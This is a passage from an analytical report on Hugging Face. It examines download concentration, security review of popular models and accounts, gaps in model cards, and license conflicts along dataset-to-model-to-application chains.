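Repeated requests seem to make up most of the public download count. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories containing pickle files had 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face's internal records, which include at most one download per user, per model, per day. By that measure, 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads in more than five years. The two counts measure different things, and the internal records may also leave out other traffic.

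### The figures for 2026

The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of repositories on Hugging Face had 99.2% of all downloads, and that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. It summarizes *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, which Hugging Face published on August 14. The hub has 2.96 million repositories, so 1.5% is about 44,400.

Downloads are very uneven, even among the most popular models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examines the 3,000 models with the most downloads in the 30 days before July 9, 2026. Together they were downloaded 2.81 billion times.

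| Group | Share of the top 3,000's downloads |
|---|---|
| Top model | 9.1% |
| Top 10 | 24.8% |
| Top 100 | 53.4% |
| Top 500 | 79.1% |
| Top 1,000 | 89.2% |

These percentages would be somewhat lower as shares of the whole hub, because the sample leaves out millions of less popular models.

The most downloaded model was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that programs can compare their meanings. It had 255.4 million downloads in 30 days, or about 99 every second. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), so the model had about 20 downloads for every user. People can download models without an account, but most of these downloads must come from automated programs.

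Hugging Face's spring 2026 report states that the top 200 models had 49.6% of all downloads, but this is probably a misquotation. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which shares four authors with the spring report, gives the same 49.6% for the 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. The top 200 might still have about half of all downloads on the public counter, since the top 100 had more than half of Friedman's total, but the 49.6% figure is not good evidence for this.

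The 85.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with earlier data. In August 2025, about 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads, so 55% had fewer. The hub grew by about 1.08 million models over the next year. Even if none of the new models had reached 200 downloads, only 71% of all models would have been below 200. Either the summer report uses a different count, or hundreds of thousands of models with at least 200 downloads have disappeared. Repeated requests can't explain the gap, because removing them lowers a model's total and would put more models below 200 in the older data.

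### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the top share, the percentage of downloads that go to the most popular models. Its value depends on the cutoff for the top group, and it doesn't show how evenly downloads are spread within that group.

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every model has the same number of downloads, to nearly 1, when one model has them all:

*G* = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ / ( *n* × Σ *x*ᵢ )

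Here *n* is the number of models, and *x*ᵢ is the downloads of model *i*, counting from the least popular.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to study competition, is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

*HHI* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

If one model has 100% of downloads, the index is 100² = 10,000. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones, so thousands of rarely used models hardly affect the result. Some researchers divide the index by 10,000 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

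In the invented hub from earlier, two of the ten repositories have 400 monthly downloads each and the other eight have 25 each. The top two have 80% of downloads, the Gini coefficient is 0.6, and the HHI is 40² + 40² + 8 × 2.5² = 3,250. If people then upload 90 more repositories that nobody downloads, the top two's share and the HHI stay the same, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.96.

Friedman's Gini coefficient of about 0.78 seems low for such an uneven hub because it covers only the top 3,000 models. If 98.5% of all repositories share 0.8% of downloads, the coefficient for the whole hub must be at least 0.985 − 0.008 = 0.977. A rise in the Gini coefficient may therefore only mean that people have uploaded more models that nobody uses.

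The HHI can make the same hub look almost perfectly competitive. Suppose 200 models share 49.6% of downloads equally. Each has 0.248%, and 0.248² is about 0.06, so together they add only 12 points out of 10,000. An equal split gives the lowest possible result, and real shares are far from equal. In Friedman's sample, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone adds 83 points, though that is still small on this scale.

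The result changes when the models are grouped by owner:

| Who owns the 200 models | Share per owner | Points added to the HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 200 developers with one model each | 0.248% | 12 |
| 10 developers with 20 models each | 4.96% | 246 |
| One developer | 49.6% | 2,460 |

The underlying downloads are the same in all of these rows. Real data show the same effect. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The top ten models had 13.2% of downloads and added about 22 points to the HHI, while the top ten developers had 53.4% and added about 463. On the public counter, 50 accounts have 80.22% of all downloads, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*.

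For security, grouping by account is often more useful than counting each model separately, because someone who takes over an account may be able to change every model in it. But grouping by the original developer can mislead. The summer report counted 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the Qwen team had published only 54 of them. An attacker who broke into the Qwen account could not change the other 28,477, and a security check of that account would not cover them.

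### How concentration changed from 2020 to 2025

*Economies of Open Intelligence* covers weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per model per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 models account for 97.6% of all downloads.

Most of their results also use a one-year window, which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They wanted to measure which models people were choosing and leave out old models that automated software keeps requesting. For example, vLLM's automated tests download OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta that few people use.

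By this measure, concentration was highest before late 2022. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90%. In 2021 the HHI began at about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries, on the scale from 0 to 1. The paper lists these two numbers in the opposite order, which can't be right because combining developers into countries can only raise the index.

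Downloads became less concentrated after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in 2022. Thousands of people adapted it to their own artistic styles and uploaded the results. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than 50%.

In 2025 concentration began to rise again. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of downloads of models from the latest year. The largest account was lmstudio-community, with 16.4%. It mostly converts other developers' models to run well on personal computers. Together with two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, it had over 22%. Users of these conversions have to trust both the original developer and the account that converted the model.

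*Economies of Open Intelligence* also reports results for a six-month window and for no window. With six months, concentration still fell and then rose again, more sharply. With no window, old models took a much larger share in recent years. The rise in 2025 therefore doesn't depend on using a window of exactly one year, although the choice of window affects the size of the rise.

The one-year window depends on creation dates, which are unreliable for the oldest models. BERT, an early language model from Google, was on the hub by 2019, so a true one-year window would exclude nearly all its downloads after June 2020. Yet a version of BERT is among the top two models in the all-time ranking, which uses this window, with 2.9% of downloads. The filter probably used Hugging Face's placeholder creation date of March 2, 2022, so some of the high concentration in the early years may come from old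 models that the researchers meant to exclude.

A new upload of an old model counts as a new model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022, but a repository with that name ranks second among models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

The data are a snapshot and exclude models that had already been removed, so they can't show how many people downloaded a malicious model before its removal.

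### A second view from language models

Download totals for the whole hub combine very different kinds of model. Only one of the ten most-downloaded models in Friedman's sample generated text, and most of the others were small models for comparing, ranking or classifying. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) instead covers about 1,500 leading open language models, roughly 0.05% of the repositories on the hub. It also considers derivatives, performance and each model's use by companies that run models for customers.

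Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also puts China ahead, with 17.1% of recent downloads to 15.8% for the United States. The two studies agree on which developers are gaining, but both rely on Hugging Face downloads, so they share some of the same errors. Lambert and Brand also cover only a selection of leading models, so their data can't show how concentrated downloads are across the rest of the hub.

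Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters (individual weights) have 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion have 1%. But there are far more small models. Lambert and Brand's ATOM Project found a smaller gap when it compared the ten most popular models in each size range. Among these, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had about four times as many downloads as the median model with over 100 billion, a result cited in Hugging Face's spring report.

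Companies' own totals can differ from the hub's. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba claimed over 3 billion downloads of its models in six months. TheCUBE Research puts Qwen's downloads on Hugging Face at about 2 billion over seven months. Alibaba may have included downloads from other sites, such as its own hub, ModelScope. Rai gives Hugging Face's 2026 totals as 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, so Qwen leads by a wide margin on either count.

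### Old models at the top

As of August, none of the 25 most-downloaded models of 2026 had been published that year. Thirteen of the 25 date from 2022, according to the summer report, though some of these are probably older and are listed under 2022 because of the placeholder date.

Interest in most models fades quickly, and Hugging Face's spring report puts the average period of active interest at about six weeks. The old models that are still among the most downloaded have mostly become parts of other software. A developer who built a search tool around all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has little reason to replace the model while it works, and every new installation of the tool requests the model again.

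Likes follow a different pattern from downloads because people tend to give them to new and famous models. Only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. In seven months, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads but only 5,156 likes. A security review that selected models by likes or press coverage would miss most of the models requested by software every day.

A one-year window would also be wrong for such a review. It excludes old models because people may no longer be choosing them, but harmful code in a file can run whether a person or an automated test loads it. Machines that run tests may even hold passwords or keys that let them publish new software. Older models can also be less secure, because their owners may no longer be watching the accounts and the weights may still be available only in pickle.

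### Checking the most popular models

Concentration makes the hub easier to defend. If about 44,400 repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, reviewing only those would cover nearly all downloads. In Ali and Case's tests, four scanners used together wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless models. At that rate, scanning the 44,400 repositories would produce about 2,500 false alarms, few enough for a team of analysts to review, compared with about 166,000 for all 2.96 million.

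A single review of the most popular models would not be enough, because the list changes. In the weekly lists that *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses, about ten models per week entered the top 200 for the first time. Owners can also change a model's files after a review, so reviewers would have to check each new revision or tell users which revision they approved.

The 99.2% figure probably also overstates how many people the review would protect. It appears to come from the public counter, where automated requests inflate the totals of the most popular models. In the internal records, models with fewer than 200 downloads accounted for 2.4% of the total. In the summer report, everything outside the top 1.5% accounted for 0.8%, a third as much. If each person counted only once a day, reviewing 44,400 repositories would cover a smaller share of downloads.

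Attackers have so far mostly used unpopular repositories. Two of the four pieces of real malware that Ali and Case describe had fewer than 130 downloads each, so a review limited to popular models would have missed both. If the share is the same in a typical month, the remaining 0.8% of downloads amounts to more than 22 million requests. Human review of popular models therefore works best alongside automatic scanning of everything else.

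### Compromising a popular account

Concentration also helps attackers who break into a popular account. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, receives about 8.5 million requests a day. Many of these only check whether a saved copy is current, so they are a poor measure of new users. They still matter for security, because if an attacker took over the account that owns the model and added harmful code, the same check would detect the new version and normally lead existing users' software to download it.

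Some of those machines would not be infected, because their programs pin a revision, or load only safetensors and refuse custom code. The attacker would also have to avoid notice, which is harder in a model that so many people use. The daily number of requests is therefore an upper limit on how often the harmful code could run through the hub, and the true number could be much lower.

Defenders can use the same concentration to decide which accounts to protect first. If 50 accounts have 80% of downloads, Hugging Face could require stronger login security for those 50 and ask a second person to approve changes to their most popular models. This wouldn't stop new malicious accounts, but it would make the most damaging kind of attack harder with little inconvenience to other users.

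Download counts don't measure how much damage an attack on a given account would do. Friedman makes a similar point about computing power, noting that two models with the same number of downloads can differ enormously in how much people use them. Hugging Face also cautions that its figures leave out private deployments and models that people use through another company's service. Ranking repositories by downloads is a reasonable way to decide which to check first, but a low-ranked model may still be running in a hospital or a bank.

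## Missing and inaccurate model cards

Users who want to know more about a repository than its download count usually read its model card. The card may be missing, lack the information they need, or be wrong. Researchers have often counted missing cards and, somewhat less often, gaps in cards, but they have done far less to check whether cards are accurate.

### How many models have a card

On Hugging Face the card is the repository's README file, so a program can easily check whether one exists. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 21,902 of 55,280 models, or 39.6%, had non-empty cards in July 2022. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports 32,111 cards for 74,970 models three months later, or 42.8%, though it also gives the share as 44.2%. Laufer and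 colleagues found that 67% of 1.86 million models had cards by 2025, which left more than 600,000 without one.

A model can count as having a card even if the card is very short. The shortest card in Laufer and colleagues' data had 11 characters, and half had no more than about 238 words.

Nearly all popular models have cards. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) selected 1,000 top models by likes and downloads, and 993 of them had a card. Derivatives also nearly always have one, but partly because of how researchers identify them. Uploaders declare a model's parent in the metadata at the top of the README, so a derivative without a README usually does not appear in the data as a derivative.

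### What the cards cover

Liang and colleagues searched the headings and text of all 32,111 cards for keywords, to see which of the standard sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

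These percentages cover only models with cards. Fewer than half of the models had one, so only about 7% of all models had a section on limitations. Limitations sections were also becoming rarer, by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while training sections were becoming more common.

Although 74.3% of cards had a training section, only a third of those sections described the training data, so roughly a quarter of all cards did. Many of the other sections gave technical settings, such as how many times the model went through the data. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues got a similar result by reading 378 randomly chosen cards. Of these, 57.7% had a heading for training data, but 30.2% left it empty, so only 27.5% had anything under it. For intended use, 52.4% had a heading and 31% left it empty. Only one card had a section on ethical considerations.

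More recent studies suggest that developers of popular models have become less open about their data. Models that disclosed available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. These percentages are weighted by downloads, so a few very popular models can move them, and they can't be compared directly with a share of model cards.

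*What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores 41 language model releases on how much they disclose about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The average was 8.9 out of 24, and no release met every requirement. When a developer released a new model in the same family, the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's releases, for example, fell from 6 points to 3.

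### Fields that are present but empty

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined the documentation of 97,940 Hugging Face models field by field, covering models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool that turns a repository's records into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a model is, where it came from and what went into it. They also cite a 2024 study by Pepe and colleagues, which found that models on the hub disclosed little about their training data or possible bias.

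The tool scores each model's documentation out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the lowest was 46.6, so a model with almost no documentation did nearly as well as the average one. The tool can fill in many fields, such as the model's name and web address, for any repository that exists.

| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.22% |
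| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The zero for intended use must come from the tool, which apparently misses this information even when a card contains it. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found headings for intended use in half of the cards they read. The same problem could largely explain why the figure for meaningful descriptions is only 0.22%. The table therefore shows what a company would get if it relied on this tool to document its models, and it probably understates what the cards contain. Text generators made up 84% of the models, so the results provide little information about other kinds.

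Gaps in model cards tend to occur together. Of the models that listed both a dataset and a research paper, 49% mentioned technical limitations, compared with 7% of those that listed neither.

### How much detail the cards give

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on eleven subjects, marking each subject as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test results and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, but often superficially. More than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs.

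Mamirov and colleagues describe choosing a diverse set of 100 cards, and even a random sample of that size could have a margin of error of as much as 10 percentage points. Their cards were probably better than average, since over 90% covered test results, while Liang and colleagues found evaluation sections in 15.4% of cards. A looser definition could explain part of that difference.

Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the 100 cards, including 97 for sections on how to use the model. All the automated counts could therefore be inaccurate, because a program that looks for particular words will miss a section with an unexpected name.

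### Whether better cards bring more downloads

To test whether a better card makes a model more popular, Liang and colleagues wrote new cards for 42 models. All the models were among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged nearly 600 words, and a Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next.

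They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone:

effect = change in models with new cards − change in comparison models

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as growth of the hub.

| Batch | Models | Change with new cards | Change in comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
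| First | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | No significant change |

The new cards had no visible effect in the first batch but a large one in the second, though with only 16 models the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 48%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is unconvincing because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second upload, and it should have affected the comparison models too.

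The trial is reasonable evidence that replacing a poor card with a good one can sometimes increase downloads of an already popular model. But it doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect, and the 29% figure should be quoted only alongside the first batch's result. Because the hub counts file requests, the trial also can't show whether more people used the models, and it didn't test whether people used them more safely.

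Wu and colleagues published the most recent comparison of popular models' cards with the rest, using the 66,909 models left after they filtered their February 2026 crawl. The median card had 451 words for popular models and 234 for the others when popularity was measured by downloads, and 483 and 240 when it was measured by likes. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and to source code on GitHub.

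Card lengths overlap a great deal between popular and less popular models. A randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen less popular one about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also trained a program to predict popularity from 26 features of a repository, and card length was the most useful feature. At its best, the program found 44% of the most-downloaded models, and 61% of the models it picked out were popular. It did worse when they trained it on one type of owner, such as companies, and tested it on another.

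Compressed models were an exception to the pattern. They made up 31% of the less-liked group but only 15% of the most-liked, while the difference by downloads was negligible. People may download a compressed copy but give their like to the original.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that longer cards make models popular. They also measured the cards' length, code and links, but not what the cards said. When they read 18 popular cards, they found that six had nothing on intended use, limitations or risks.

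### Templates and machine-written cards

Some of the growth in cards comes from software that writes them automatically. About 30% of derivative models in Laufer and colleagues' data have a card with the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". On average, a derivative's card is about half as long as its parent's.

Templates can raise fill rates without adding any documentation. If software generates a card with a heading for intended use and the developer leaves that section empty, a program that checks for headings still counts it as present. This may explain why so many of the cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read had empty sections.

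Automatically generated text can still be useful. Two training tools generated 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found. Without those 542, the share of cards with such a section would have been 0.3% instead of 2%. The generated sections reported estimated carbon emissions, which few developers would have worked out by hand. Software can record what happens during training, often more reliably than a person, but the developer has to supply the model's intended use and say whether they had permission to use the data.

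Language models can now write a whole card from a repository's files and related papers. Toma and colleagues tested this on 48 models, and 26 of the cards (54%) were entirely correct. The others typically had one inaccurate section. Some errors were guesses, and others were claims the cited source did not support. The generated cards averaged 0.9 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals, so a card can closely resemble the original and still contain errors.

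These 48 models were also unusually well documented, because Toma and colleagues selected only models whose cards already had at least 1,000 words. A linked paper helped the language model more than any other source. Only 13.5% of the models in Erfan and colleagues' sample listed a paper, so machine-written cards would probably be less accurate for poorly documented models, which need them most.

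### Checking whether a card is true

To test a card's accuracy, a researcher has to compare it with something else.

| What the card states | What to compare it with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network and number of layers | The configuration file | A correct configuration doesn't show who trained the weights |
| Number of parameters | The weight files | Compression can make the count harder to read |
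| Parent model | The parent's weights | The two networks need compatible designs |
| Training data and method | A linked paper or the source repository | The paper may describe another version |
| Test results | A new run of the same test | Different settings can give different scores |

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a model's configuration as a mandatory blueprint. If the configuration gives the wrong number of layers, the model will normally fail to load or work badly, whereas a mistake in the model card doesn't affect how the model runs.

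Model names often include the type of network or the task. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) presents DARA, a tool that infers these properties from the network's structure so a researcher can compare them with the model's label. Its accuracy was 99% for model type, 72% for exact architecture and 76.3% for task.

These percentages measure DARA's accuracy, not the share of names on the hub that are correct. DARA isn't accurate enough to count wrong task labels. If 5% of labels were wrong, it would also flag nearly a quarter of the correct ones, so most of its warnings would be mistaken. It is much better suited to checking the model type.

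**Declared parents.** Uploaders to Hugging Face can name a model's parent, but the field is optional and Hugging Face doesn't verify it. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models on the hub have no documented parent. Some of these are original models with no parent to declare, so the share of derivatives without a documented parent must be lower.

Researchers can test whether a model was derived from its claimed parent by comparing the two models' weights. Comparing hashes won't work, because fine-tuning changes them. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a method that removes the patterns that separately trained models have in common. It then compares what is left in each part of the two networks and checks the resulting score against scores for unrelated models. The method can't detect when a model learned only from another model's answers,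 because the new model's weights were trained from scratch.

*modelDNA* does a similar check using only samples of the weights. It can also estimate the proportions of the models combined in a merge. Its developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so it reports probabilities instead of a yes or no.

Both methods can expose a false claim about a particular model, but neither paper estimates how many declared parents on the hub are wrong.

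Lang Oreamuno and colleagues checked whether the text in each section of a model card matched its heading. In 21.6% of cards, the section for general details about the model contained something else. This check only tests how cards are organized, so a false statement under the right heading would pass.

User complaints suggest which claims cause trouble. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines 662 discussions about 38 language and multimedia models on Hugging Face. Some users could not reproduce published test results. The results may have been wrong, or the card may have left out a setting that the user needed.

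The large surveys of model cards do not estimate how many cards contain false statements, and a card with every section filled in may be less accurate than a short one.

### Which gaps matter for security

**Origin.** Users need to know who trained a model and whether the account offering it belongs to that developer. Some of the malware described earlier posed as well-known models such as Qwen2 and MiniLM. An attacker can copy the real model's card along with its name, so a detailed card doesn't prove where a model came from. A link from the developer's own website to the repository is much better evidence.

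**Parent model.** If researchers find a fault in a model, they need to identify its derivatives to warn the people who use them. They can't do this from metadata that omits the parent. Metadata that names the wrong parent can be worse, because a user who finds that model safe may wrongly conclude that the derivative is safe too.

Someone who tampers with training data may be able to make a model misbehave on particular inputs. If the model card names the data, other people can examine it, but the name alone doesn't prove that the developer used that data or that nobody had tampered with it.

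**Loading instructions.** Many people copy the example code from a card. If that code turns on the trust flag, opens a pickle file or leaves out the commit hash, everyone who copies it takes on the same weakness. When a card has no instructions, users have to look elsewhere, perhaps in an old forum post. Such difficulties are common. Liu and colleagues labeled 121 discussions as about running or deploying a model and 72 as about documentation or tutorials.

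A missing citation or carbon estimate has almost no bearing on whether a model is safe to load. Missing test results and limitations matter more, but mainly to people who rely on the model's answers. For example, a hospital needs to know that a model performs badly on scans of children, but that would not help it detect malicious code. Completeness scores usually combine all these fields, so a developer can raise a model's score by adding an energy figure while leaving out where the weights came from.

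## Wrong, missing and dropped licenses

A developer in a hurry may check only a model's license label, such as "apache-2.0". The label matters because copyright law reserves most rights in a work to its owner. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) explains that a license is the owner's permission to copy, change or share the work on certain conditions, and that anyone who breaks those conditions may be infringing copyright.

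A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, allows almost any use, as long as anyone who passes the work on keeps its license text and copyright notice. A copyleft license, such as the GPL, also requires anyone who shares an adapted version to release it under the same or a compatible license. Creative Commons, whose licenses are common for datasets, calls this condition share-alike. A use-restricted license, such as OpenRAIL or Meta's Llama license, prohibits uses such as surveillance and usually requires later versions to keep the same prohibitions. Some Creative Commons licenses also prohibit commercial use.

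Researchers have counted four defects:

- The owner states no license.
- The label conflicts with the license of something the model was made from.
- Somebody reuses the work and drops the conditions attached to it.
- The label is there, but the license text or copyright notice that it requires is not.

### One chain with all four defects

Suppose a university publishes a dataset of recipes under CC BY-SA, a share-alike license. Some of the recipes come from a website that states no license. A developer trains a model on the dataset and uploads the model to Hugging Face, labeled Apache-2.0 but without a license file. A startup builds a meal-planning application that includes a copy of the model and publishes everything on GitHub under MIT without crediting anyone.

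| Step | What happens | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Website to dataset | The university copies recipes that nobody gave it permission to use | No license stated |
| Dataset to model | The developer replaces CC BY-SA with Apache-2.0 | Conflicting label, if the dataset's license binds the model |
| Model repository | The developer adds a label but no license text or copyright notice | Label without the required text |
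| Model to application | The startup leaves out the Apache license, the credits and the share-alike condition | Dropped obligations |

The startup could check the model's label and find nothing wrong, because Apache-2.0 lets an application use MIT for its own code. It would learn about the share-alike condition only by looking up the dataset. It also couldn't copy the developer's copyright notice, because the developer never wrote one.

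The startup's position would be stronger if its application included only the line of Python that downloads the model, and not the weights themselves. Many license conditions apply only to people who distribute copies, and the startup would not be distributing any.

### Models with no stated license

Most models on Hugging Face have no usable license label. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Stalnaker and colleagues of 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets, in which 65.0% of the models and 74.7% of the datasets had no recognizable license. The result was similar in a larger collection from April 2025. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 605,367 license labels for 1.63 million models, so at most 37% of the models had a label. About one in seven of those labels was too vague to classify.

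Popular models are much more likely to have a license. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licenses and another 21.2% had licenses with acceptable-use rules.

A public model without a license is not free for anyone to use, because its owner keeps all rights by default. Many owners probably wouldn't object to others using their models, but a company can't rely on that. Asking owners to add a license often fails. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 171 discussions about licenses on language models' pages and found that 52% were about adding a missing license. Half of the 171 discussions were still open, compared with 12% of similar discussions on GitHub.

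*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* describes a program that predicts a model's missing license label from its configuration and tags. In a collection of 317,133 language models, more than half of the license fields were empty. Filling the gaps raised the number of license histories that the researchers could trace from 60,965 to 131,356, while the share of license patterns they judged incompatible rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. This suggests that models with missing labels don't have a much worse mix of licenses than the rest. But the program predicts only what an uploader would probably have chosen, so a predicted label doesn't mean that the owner has given permission to use the model.

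### Labels that conflict with earlier licenses

Derivatives of a model usually keep its license label. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parent-derivative pairs and found different labels in 15%. Some of these changes are harmless, such as a switch from MIT to Apache-2.0, but others look like violations. Google's Gemma license restricts certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, yet derivatives that changed this label most often changed it to Apache-2.0 or MIT.

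To count how many license changes violate the original license, researchers need rules for which licenses can follow it. Jewitt and colleagues built a rule engine called LicenseRec for their 2025 audit. It treats each license as a set of permissions, duties and prohibitions, and reports a conflict when one license requires something that the other forbids. They started from an existing table of compatible software licenses, added Creative Commons' own rules, and worked out the compatibility of AI licenses by hand. Many AI licenses require an application that uses the model to include the model's license terms, even if the application's own code has a different license.

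They then applied the rules to three kinds of link:

1. Datasets to models, using the training datasets that uploaders had listed in the metadata.
2. Models to applications, by searching GitHub for the names of 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and checking that the code actually loaded them.
3. Datasets to applications, by joining the first two.

The audit covers 364,917 datasets, 1.63 million models and 136,375 GitHub projects, but its results for applications are based on the 6,999 models it found in use. It used ScanCode, a tool that recognizes license texts, to identify each application's license from its files.

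LicenseRec found license violations in 128,568 of 362,424 links between models and applications (35.5%). In about 97% of these violations, a permissive license replaced a more restrictive one. The violation rate between datasets and models was 17.5%. LicenseRec could suggest an acceptable license for 86.4% of the violations between models and applications.

The 35.5% depends heavily on the rules. Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of rules to the same data, one from the European Union's license advice tool and one from the PeaTMOSS study, and got much lower rates:

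| Link | LicenseRec | EU rules | PeaTMOSS rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

Nearly all of the gap between 35.5% and 3.2% comes from AI licenses, which the older rules were not written for. Changes from an AI license to a permissive one account for 84.9% of the violations between models and applications. Without these cases, 19,354 violations would remain, or 5.3% of links.

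LicenseRec rightly takes AI licenses into account, but 35.5% is probably too high an estimate of how often applications break the law. The researchers found applications by searching for code that loads a model by its name on the hub, and many of these applications may never distribute the weights. Whether such an application has to include the model's license depends on the license's wording, which a table of broad categories can't include.

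Wang and colleagues used even stricter rules in their study of applications built on language models. They started with 12,180 GitHub projects that load models from Hugging Face, then used metadata to trace the 3,988 models back to their parent models and to 708 training datasets. They described each license by 23 terms, such as commercial use, and recorded whether the license permits, forbids or requires each one. They counted a conflict if a license was more permissive on any term than the one before it in the chain. By this test, 35,726 of 68,778 chains (52%) had at least one conflict.

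But most of these conflicts would not be a lawyer's first concern. Among the most common pairings, those with no license on one side made up about 62% of all conflicts between applications and models, and those of MIT and Apache-2.0 made up another 23%. About 15% of the conflicts were of other kinds, though that doesn't translate directly into a share of chains, because one chain can have several conflicts. Wang and colleagues count MIT and Apache-2.0 as conflicting because the two licenses differ on patents and attribution. Jewitt and colleagues put both in the same permissive category, so they don't count a switch between them as a loss.

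To check their results, Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to the developers. Eleven developers confirmed the problem, nine denied it and 40 had not replied. All 11 confirmed cases involved an AI license or a Creative Commons license, and none was a conflict between MIT and Apache-2.0. One was deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection, a model labeled Apache-2.0 although one of its training datasets prohibits commercial use; its license problem has since been fixed. The researchers chose the 60 cases because they were popular and easy to correct, so the replies can't be used to estimate the error rate for the other conflicts.

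### How often conditions survive reuse

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues followed licenses along whole chains from dataset to model to application. They sorted 270 license names into six families, such as permissive and copyleft, and put missing or vague ones in a seventh, "unknown". They then checked whether each family was still present at the next step. They call the loss or replacement of a license along a chain "license laundering", although they can't show from their data that anyone did it on purpose.

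Of 232,270 chains, 62.3% included at least one dataset, model or application with an unknown license. In 88.8% of the chains where the dataset's license was unknown, the model still had a definite license label. A few datasets account for most of these cases. ImageNet-1K, a widely used collection of labeled pictures with no stated license, led to 243 models and, through them, to 1,709 applications. Of those models, 208 had a definite license label. The 62.3% may be somewhat too high, because the unknown group includes the label "other", which some owners use for a license they wrote themselves.

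In the remaining 87,639 chains, every step had a known license, but 37.5% still lost at least one license family along the way.

- Share-alike survived from dataset to application in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7%.
- Copyleft survived in 0.9% of steps from dataset to model and 39.0% of steps from model to application.
- AI licenses showed the opposite pattern, with 55.8% surviving the first step and 4.2% the second.
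- Permissive licenses survived the whole chain in 95.1% of cases.

Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a model that writes code, and had a known license, 314 had dropped the model's use restrictions.

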